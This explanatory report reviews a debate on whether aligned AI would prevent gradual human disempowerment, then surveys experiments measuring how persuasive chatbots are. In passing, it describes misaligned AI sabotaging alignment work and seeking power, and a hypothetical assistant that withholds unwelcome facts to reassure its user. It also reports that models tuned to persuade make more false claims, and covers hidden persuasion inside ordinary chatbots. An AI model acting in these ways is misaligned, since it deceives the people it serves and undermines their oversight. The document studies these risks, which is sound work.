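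Greenblatt also expects people to keep their influence without much cooperation. This relies on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" that people with equally capable aligned AI could copy whatever a ruthless rival or an unaligned AI could do to gain influence. Each group should therefore keep about the share of influence it started with, provided it saves instead of spending everything and can survive physical attacks, for example with biological weapons.

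Greenblatt argues only that some humans would remain in control, and accepts that power might become extremely unequal, and even that industry might destroy most of the biosphere while humans survived. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect most people to lose their influence.

### Replies from the disempowerment paper's authors

#### Duvenaud on the price of cooperation

Duvenaud agreed with Greenblatt that aligned AI would try to help its user avoid destructive competition. But people compete on many levels at once, as workers, companies, parties and countries, and a good adviser can't make the others cooperate. Duvenaud thought humanity may be fine if cooperating is easy, but if it is hard, people may knowingly end up in destructive competition anyway.

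Duvenaud imagined a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than any human. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want them to favour the country's own interests, so it gets a confused mix of both. Factions then compete to edit the instructions, until the AI mainly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else becomes permanently marginal. Greenblatt agreed that infighting could give a powerful AI a goal badly at odds with humanity's interests, and that this could be an existential problem. Greenblatt's argument doesn't cover this scenario, because it is about AI aligned with a person and nobody in the scenario has such an AI.

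In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that if people's only income came from the government, the way to get ahead would be to persuade it to give their group more, so many people may feel forced to become full-time activists. He added that they might also have to compete with simulated beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better than humans, and that cost far less to support. An honest assistant could give each citizen good advice by telling them to campaign harder, but the advice would be of little use if everyone followed it.

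Duvenaud has since granted that AI aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment by itself. He has also said that the problem is perhaps a subset or extension of alignment.

#### Krueger's three points

Krueger, another of the paper's authors, sees present institutions as highly dysfunctional and expects AI to make them worse. Krueger made three points against the idea that good advice would save them:

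- An organisation that waits for humans to think will lose. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a real one is suicidal.
- Leaders who turn down a profitable arrangement because it would disempower humans will struggle to stay in office. Those who care most about their immediate survival will replace them, and will feel powerful even as they hand more decisions to AI.
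- Ideologies that favour racing ahead or giving AI control will spread, because they endorse whatever wins. Krueger thinks this has already begun.

Greenblatt replied that speed isn't the issue, because a person can let an aligned AI make every decision and still get to spend the profits. Corruption and poor coordination waste a lot, but Greenblatt saw them as mostly shifting power from some people to others. Krueger answered that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already hold power that no particular person controls.

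Krueger then offered a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt changed the model so that B was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, which gives B an even chance at the outset. If alignment is solved, B's chance stays close to one half, because B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and let the humans decide later what to do with the winnings. Keeping the humans alive in the meantime takes relatively few resources, since feeding everyone on Earth requires only about 1% of the world's output today.

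Greenblatt also worked through the case where alignment isn't solved. Suppose B pauses for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six, and its humans keep control in half of those. The humans' chance of keeping control is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was. Greenblatt would call this loss a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment.

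Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about whether teams must make sacrifices for safety once or repeatedly. Greenblatt thinks that a pause of this kind, if it works, gets a team to AI that helps keep its successors aligned. Krueger imagines an aligned AI offering to build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and its owner accepting. If an owner took ten such gambles and the risks were independent, the chance of all ten successors being aligned would be about 35%. Krueger adds that people will need strong evidence before they can responsibly trust even a perfectly aligned AI. Gathering that evidence will be expensive, and people who don't bother will have an advantage.

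#### Kulveit on who is asking

Kulveit doubts that leaders are as free as Greenblatt's argument requires. A chief executive or prime minister partly pursues personal goals but also serves the institution, which rewards them with money and status for keeping it growing. Much of this happens without the leader noticing. Companies and states will develop and use most AI, so AI may end up aligned with these institutions, whose interests match human interests less well than people suppose. Kulveit doesn't think anyone is seriously trying to align current AI with individual users.

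Kulveit imagined an AI adviser that politely confirms its user is losing power and says only a massive reform of government would help. It then explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because other AI systems oversee the adviser on the state's behalf, and offers mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt agrees that aligning all AI with organisations' missions, such as a non-profit's, would be dangerous, but expects people in charge to be too shrewd to give up control that way. This expectation seems most plausible when someone openly proposes the handover as a single decision. It is less reassuring if control passes to the institution through hundreds of small changes that each save money.

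A commenter who tried to explain Kulveit's outlook questioned the word "wise" in the first step. Companies will train AI for work that pays, so it might become superb at that work but stay poor at predicting slow institutional change, which offers little data to learn from. An AI might also pass every available test of alignment and still have faults that show only after decades.

### People who don't want the advice

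Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued both sides in the same LessWrong discussion. His hopeful argument was close to Greenblatt's view. He also made a pessimistic argument, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create it.

Religious fundamentalists who hear that an AI talks people out of their faith will choose a different AI. Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, and Byrnes thinks they would all have warned him against price controls. Chávez either didn't ask, didn't listen, or cared about something else. An AI adviser would have faced the same obstacles.

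Byrnes gives the example of the US officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic. An AI might have told them that this was a terrible idea, but only if they had asked. Byrnes expected junior staff to ask about the standard procedure, and senior staff to ask which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An AI could answer both questions well without anyone learning that the policy was a mistake.

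Another commenter used the strategy-stealing assumption to argue that the damage would be limited, because people who take good advice would keep their influence while those who ignore it lose theirs. Even if only 1% of people listened, human control would shrink by a factor of a hundred and then stop shrinking. Byrnes answered that this argument fails for problems that can be solved only if nearly everyone cooperates. If half of all decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty against cutting corners on AI oversight, but the other half refuse to take part, the race to cut corners continues.

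Kulveit adds that values conflict even within one person, who may want both to know the truth and to keep a comforting belief. An AI that starts from these conflicting values and keeps refining them could produce almost any result, including a very bad one. Kulveit doesn't accept that researchers can assume this problem away or leave it to future AI, but admits that existing models already do much of this refining and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

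### Davidson's claim that the danger needs misalignment

Davidson reviewed the disempowerment paper and concluded that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at two known dangers. Davidson thought all humans could conceivably lose control even after developers solved alignment, but considered this much less likely than either of those dangers.

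The main reason to think such AI would remove the problem is that the people in power would have so much to lose. Davidson asked how the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would become powerless if truthful, superintelligent assistants kept warning them. These people would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

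Davidson also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Reasonably well-aligned systems would improve the next ones, while badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson concluded that society could leave much of the problem until it began to appear, because a slow process gives people time to understand it. Krueger would object that the people able to act by then may be those who gained from handing over control.

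The LessWrong commenter who had asked for one simple story reached a similar view. The commenter thought total disempowerment was unlikely as long as three conditions held: developers could stop their AI from telling serious lies, no powerful society gave AI strong property rights before establishing that it was aligned, and no global war made recklessness look sensible. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed, but could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of the three failed completely, and expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first.

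Davidson then tried to build a story in which alignment is solved and humans lose control anyway. Developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because it would criticise the companies that make it and because customers prefer to hear good things about themselves and their political side. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. To avoid admitting any of this, the companies also deceive their own staff. When catastrophe approaches, no AI that people trust warns them.

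Davidson found the story more convincing than expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and companies could keep truthful models for internal use.

### An assistant that only reassures

Suppose the manager of a city's water supply has let AI run more of the plant each year. The manager is proud of this but a little nervous, and every Friday asks an AI assistant for reasons to feel good about the week. The assistant truthfully answers that costs are down, there were no leaks and customers are happy. It also has staff records showing that the last two engineers able to run the plant by hand will retire in the spring and that nobody is training replacements. The manager never asks about this, so the assistant never mentions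 it.

In the spring the engineers leave. The city now relies on a system that it cannot check or replace, even though nobody has lied, disobeyed an order or seized power. A single city in this position could hire engineers from somewhere else, but there may be none left to hire if every other city's manager has the same kind of assistant.

Whether the assistant did what its user wanted depends on what "wanted" means:

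| Meaning of "what the user wants" | What the assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Lists the week's good news | The manager finds out about the engineers too late |
| What serves the user's long-term interest | Mentions the engineers, although it spoils the mood | Someone has to judge what the manager's interests are, and the manager may switch to a more pleasant assistant |
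| What the user would endorse on reflection | Works out what the manager would want to hear after calm thought with all the facts, and probably mentions the engineers | The answer may depend on how the manager reflects, and on how AI has already changed the manager's views |

Christiano's definition doesn't specify which of these meanings applies. He thought "what H wants", where H is the human, was even harder to pin down than "trying", and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem. But his aligned assistant uses judgment about when to check with its user, weighing how much is at stake, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. It would probably ask the manager at least once whether bad news was welcome. If the manager said no, the definition wouldn't determine what the assistant should do next.

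Greenblatt's argument can work with an assistant that only follows requests, as long as someone with power requests an honest forecast. For a user like the manager, it needs an assistant that acts on the second or third meaning. The researchers focused on disempowerment can make their case most easily under the first meaning, because an assistant can obey perfectly while its user loses control. Under the other two, they have to argue from competition, for example by showing that every manager hears about the engineers and still can't afford to train new ones, because cities that train engineers lose business to cities that don't.

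Byrnes pointed out a drawback of an assistant that looks after its user's long-term interest. Its developers have to decide that some preferences, such as wanting to stay well informed, count for more than others, such as wanting to be left in peace. The assistant is then designed to make people wiser whether or not they asked for it, and many people will refuse to use it. It also weakens the common safety argument that humans stay in control and can correct the AI's mistakes, because the AI is changing the people who are supposed to correct it.

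Reflection avoids some of this by deferring to the user's own considered judgement, but that judgement may be hard to identify. In *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a reply to Dai's post, a commenter noted that humans and AI will influence each other constantly, making it harder over time to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. People will also disagree about which changes were harmful, since the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Dai's first problem therefore remains even in the most demanding version of alignment.

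Davidson's claim also depends on what "want" means. The water manager's assistant is aligned if what a user wants is what they ask for, but misaligned if it is what serves their long-term interests. So Davidson can be right that convincing stories of disempowerment need misaligned AI, and Kulveit and colleagues can also be right that aligning AI with its designers' intentions is not enough.

### What could move the disagreement

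Agreeing on a meaning would leave several factual disputes, and observations could bear on each of them.

The most direct evidence would be how powerful people respond to unwelcome advice. If Greenblatt is right, boards and ministries will ask AI where their plans are leading and change course when they learn that those plans threaten their own control. On Byrnes's pessimistic view, they will ask narrower questions, or keep asking until they get an answer they like. Records of ordinary users' requests are some help, but records from inside institutions would be more useful because Greenblatt's argument depends on what the people in charge do.

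The market for candid assistants is easier to observe. The scenario in which nobody sells truthful AI would become less plausible if a company released a model that volunteers bad news and kept its customers. It would gain support if customers left for a more flattering rival and the company then softened its model. The result may differ between consumers, who often want comfort, and businesses that lose money when they are wrong.

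Testing Krueger and Greenblatt's disagreement about the competitive disadvantage of safety would take several generations of AI. Researchers could compare companies that keep human approval for major decisions with competitors that don't. If the first group falls behind once and then keeps pace, the evidence would favor Greenblatt's view that the disadvantage is a one-time setback. If the gap widens with each new generation, it would favor Krueger's view.

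Researchers can already test whether AI is wise enough to give the warning. They could take a model whose training data ends by some date, give it an institution's records up to that date, and ask it to predict how much control the institution's members would have 20 years later. Good predictions would support the first step of Greenblatt's argument, but they wouldn't show that anyone would act on them.

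Today's assistants are neither as wise nor as well aligned as Greenblatt's argument assumes, so a critic can blame most of their failures on the technology. The most informative cases will be those in which an AI clearly and correctly warned someone with the power to act, and that person understood the warning but carried on. Such a case supports Duvenaud and Krueger if the person carried on because competitors would have gained from a pause, and Byrnes if the person preferred not to think about the warning.

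## Measuring how persuasive AI is

Most of the paths from changed beliefs to catastrophe depend on AI being able to change what people think or do. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a higher fuel tax. They recruit a few thousand adults online, ask them to rate the tax from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), and randomly split them into two groups. People in the treatment group spend about ten minutes exchanging messages with a model instructed to argue for the tax. People in the control group chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the tax again.

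If the treatment group's average is now 56 and the control group's is 46, the effect is 10 percentage points. Researchers need the control group because people's answers often shift a little when they answer the same question twice. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups already differed in some way that explains the gap.

An effect of 10 points is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It also may not change any votes, because someone whose support for the tax rises from 20 to 30 still opposes it. When the outcome is a yes-or-no act, such as signing a petition, an effect of one percentage point means that one more person in every hundred did it.

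Some studies use a five-point scale and others a 100-point one, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD) to compare them. If ratings of the fuel tax have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 10 points is an effect of 0.4 SD. Papers also give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effect sizes consistent with the data. If that range includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown an effect.

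### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK. The participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained to persuade. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another.

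The Levers study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | What the researchers compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Models with ten times as much computing power behind their training | 1.6 |
| The developer's own post-training (training after a model has learned from its main body of text) | Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
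| Post-training for persuasion | Replies chosen by a second model that predicts which will persuade best | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Prompting | An instruction to use facts and evidence, against a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Models with information about the participant, against models without it | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness rose with model size most clearly among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Larger commercial models, which companies train by different and mostly secret methods, weren't reliably more persuasive than smaller ones.

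The results on post-training bear on the fear that a government or company could entrench itself by having more persuasive AI than its rivals. A developer with a better training method could gain an advantage that others can't easily copy. But the researchers raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Rivals with little money might therefore catch up. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, by contrast, produced no clear gain.

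Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. No method of personalising raised the persuasive effect by more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the Levers result. Neither study rules out a stronger effect from an assistant with years of information about its user, because the models in these experiments had only a short profile.

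#### More facts, and more false ones

The most effective of the eight prompts was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. The others included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, and use deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences and listen without judging.

To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the versions they tested. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so something else that varies with that number could explain part of the association.

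An AI model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If he is right, a campaign that asks for the most persuasive chatbot could spread a lot of falsehood without intending to.

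The researchers also estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Each participant exchanged messages with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

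About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. Waldron reports that chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

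Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that chatbots were more persuasive when discussing policies than when discussing a candidate's personality. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success, and when the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, although they were instructed to stick to the facts.

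### AI against human persuaders

A chatbot can change minds without being more persuasive than a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI and human persuasion, with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by only 0.02 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is not a statistically significant difference.

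The results behind the average differed a lot, and chance would not explain about three quarters of the variation between them. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven of the comparisons tested a single written message, with no conversation.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that most of the variation in results came from the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation, which would explain why newer studies find AI ahead. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis is weak evidence for it. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference when they examined each factor alone. Conversation came out well ahead only when they considered all the factors together. That analysis also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, and they warned that 12 results are too few to support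 it.

#### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In June 2026, a team led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much stronger test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three of the four experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes.

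The team tried to help the human debaters perform at their best. It offered a top prize of £1,000 to the most persuasive people in each expert group. Debaters voted on which policy questions to debate and were paid for about eight hours of research on them.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week to prepare | 6.9 |
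| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions; three weeks to prepare | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours of training against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to argue with facts | About 13 |

AI beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). It led on all ten policies. The team also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none reliably did better than AI. The best individual, a coached debater, scored 9.9.

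Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had changed people's minds, and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

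#### What happened when AI had to slow down

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to reply, while AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. The team therefore tested a version of AI that had to roughly match the debaters' message length and reply speed.

Models don't keep to a word limit reliably, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to reach the overall average they wanted. For example, if the intended average was 51 words and messages had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half would be 42. The delay was easier to control because the software could hold back each reply.

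The slower AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants also said they had learned less and found its arguments weaker, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell less.

The number of claims predicted persuasion for both humans and AI, and did so better than the number of words. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. This suggests that AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more, rather than because it had found an irresistible argument. But the restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. A long, fast reply may also leave people less time to think of objections.

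Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Neither a person nor an AI can deliver 300 words in a second when speaking at a normal pace. Canvassers may also lose much of their skill when they have to type. The team points out that friends and doctors, whom people already trust, might do better than any of the humans it tested.

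### From opinions to actions

In most of the paths to catastrophe, a change of opinion matters only if people act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children over seven years. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus.

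AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. The canvassers' firm knew the cause well, so the topic probably doesn't explain why they did worse than AI.

An earlier study of petitions shows why researchers can't simply infer actions from opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

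But the models and prompts that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Of the eight prompts, the one telling the AI to argue with facts about the issue changed opinions most and increased signing least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had opposed a petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The comparison covered only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a modest relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures.

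These findings suggest that a group trying to gain power might do better to use AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. However, the actions in the experiments are very different from those in the takeover path. People give up very little when they sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus, while an engineer who disables a safeguard risks their job and perhaps much more.

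### How such experiments can mislead

#### People had agreed to pay attention

Almost all participants in these experiments were paid to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) points out that a campaign must first get people to receive a message and then get them to accept it. Paying participants ensures that they receive it. If a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 13 points, but only one person in 50 is willing to talk to it, average opinion in the population moves by about a quarter of a point.

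In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention the harder part of persuasion. The Levers study offers some evidence that people don't mind persuasive conversations with AI once they have started. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already chosen to take a survey, which most voters never do.

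#### They reported their opinions straight away

Most headline figures come from questions people answered minutes after the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the Levers study, and about a third in the *Nature* study.

In the longest follow-up, from the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

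Some of the change was therefore real, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep pretending for months. But little of the change from a single conversation lasts. That may not matter to a campaign that speaks to people the day before an election. An ideology can become permanent only if people's beliefs last, however, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would produce lasting beliefs.

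#### Many had weak views on the topic

Opinions that people have barely considered are easier to change. For the first part of the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in either direction. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on low-stakes questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening.

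The *Nature* study shows how much the topic can matter. Chatbots moved Americans by only a few points on Trump and Harris, but Vargiu and Nai report double-digit effects on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Weakly held views can't fully explain the larger effects, because Canadians and Poles moved by about 10 points on the leading candidates in their own elections. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found that AI messages changed attitudes to policies as divisive as a ban on assault weapons.

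None of these topics is nearly as central to a person's identity as religion or loyalty to a country, so a result on housing policy is weak evidence about whether AI could change those commitments.

### How the results compare with Barnes's definitions

In 2021, Barnes defined "highly competent" and "moderately competent" persuasion. The definitions are useful because they predate most of this evidence. They also set a different test, since they don't require AI to beat a human expert.

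In the definition of *highly competent persuasion*, a person first learns that they will talk to an AI avatar that may lie, manipulate them and show them realistic fake videos. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the definition if there is about an even chance that, for the next few days, the person trusts it more than other sources of information.

None of these experiments has shown anything like this. Researchers have met two of the easier conditions separately: the *Nature* participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and its effect lasted longer than a few days. But those participants were judging candidates, and nobody asked whether they now preferred the chatbot to their newspaper. The closest evidence on trust is slight. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that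 people whom a model had argued towards a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those it had argued away from one.

It's also unclear how much a warning protects people. Tomaino and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. A warning about motives may work better, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased.

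*Moderately competent persuasion* has two versions, based on the AI companion and the trusted assistant in Barnes's account of how an ideology could become permanent. The companion meets the definition if there is about an even chance that, after some months, its user has bonded with it and it influences their opinions as much as a partner would, while someone else chooses what it argues for.

The experiments have met the last condition, at least in short conversations, because the models generally argued for whichever side the researchers gave them. They haven't tested the bond or its influence. The closest long-term test is evidence against such influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks moved those views by only 0.034 SD. A chatbot that people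 use for errands may have much less influence than one they love, so the companion definition is still unmet, but this result doesn't rule it out.

The assistant meets the definition if there is about an even chance that its user comes to trust it more than they trust their friends on things they can't check, and if the user also finds it hard to switch to another product. Persuasion experiments don't test this, because the researchers choose the topic and the conversation ends within minutes. To test it properly, researchers would have to follow people for months and record who they consult, what they stop checking and whether they could still manage without the assistant.

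## Checking whether persuasion in experiments carries over to everyday use

Participants in persuasion experiments agreed to debate politics with a chatbot, but most people use chatbots for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a dinner. In a field experiment published in November 2026, Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, tested whether a chatbot can still change people's views in such ordinary use.

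### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla registered the plan for the study in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy. It did so only when the topic came up naturally, and it didn't reveal what it was doing.
- A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining people also used the unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

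Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly up to 0.09 SD either way, though adjusting for people's starting views would shrink it. An effect of 0.034 SD is therefore hard to tell from zero. But the margin is narrow enough to make it very unlikely that hidden argument worked even half as well as the open conversation.

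The open conversation's larger effect more likely came from containing far more argument than from being open about its aim. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the aim makes a chatbot less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, forbidding the AI to use facts cut its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that slips in a remark while helping with a household budget has little room for facts.

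The average also fits two very different explanations. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, and those users changed their views as much as people in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. It would be about the same if the policy came up for everybody and hidden argument hardly worked at all. In the first case, people were protected because they seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and they would lose that protection on subjects they raise every day, such as their health or their money.

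### Persuasion is hard to find in the wild

Tadepalli, writing the same month, looked for effects outside experiments. Tadepalli argued that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use AI that beats champion debaters, its effects should already be visible, but found hardly any.

The main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and admitted that they had not had much success. Republicans spent about 90% of this money and lost heavily. If the adverts had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

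This evidence is weaker than it looks. Adverts made with AI don't offer the live conversation and large supply of facts that gave chatbots their advantage in the laboratory. Parties also lose elections for many reasons. Polls that can miss by four points couldn't reveal a swing of half a point, and any opinions the adverts changed early in the campaign would already have been in the polls.

Text messages make a better test because they involve an actual exchange. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns trying AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted, and nobody has reported how much these voters' opinions changed.

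Tadepalli thinks laboratory experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold the belief very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A door-to-door canvasser has none of these advantages. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also stresses the difficulty of getting people's attention, and adds that changing a view they already hold is even harder. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses as well as bad ones. A health service with a very persuasive chatbot, for example, still has to find smokers who want to talk to it.

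#### Influence operations

Foreign propagandists have fewer scruples than campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on those it catches using ChatGPT. The first covered five operations, and none scored above two on the Breakout Scale, which measures from one to six how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

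Later reports describe propagandists using AI mostly for routine office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says operators typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators created fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants who supported an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and to polish their work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a ban in August on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel.

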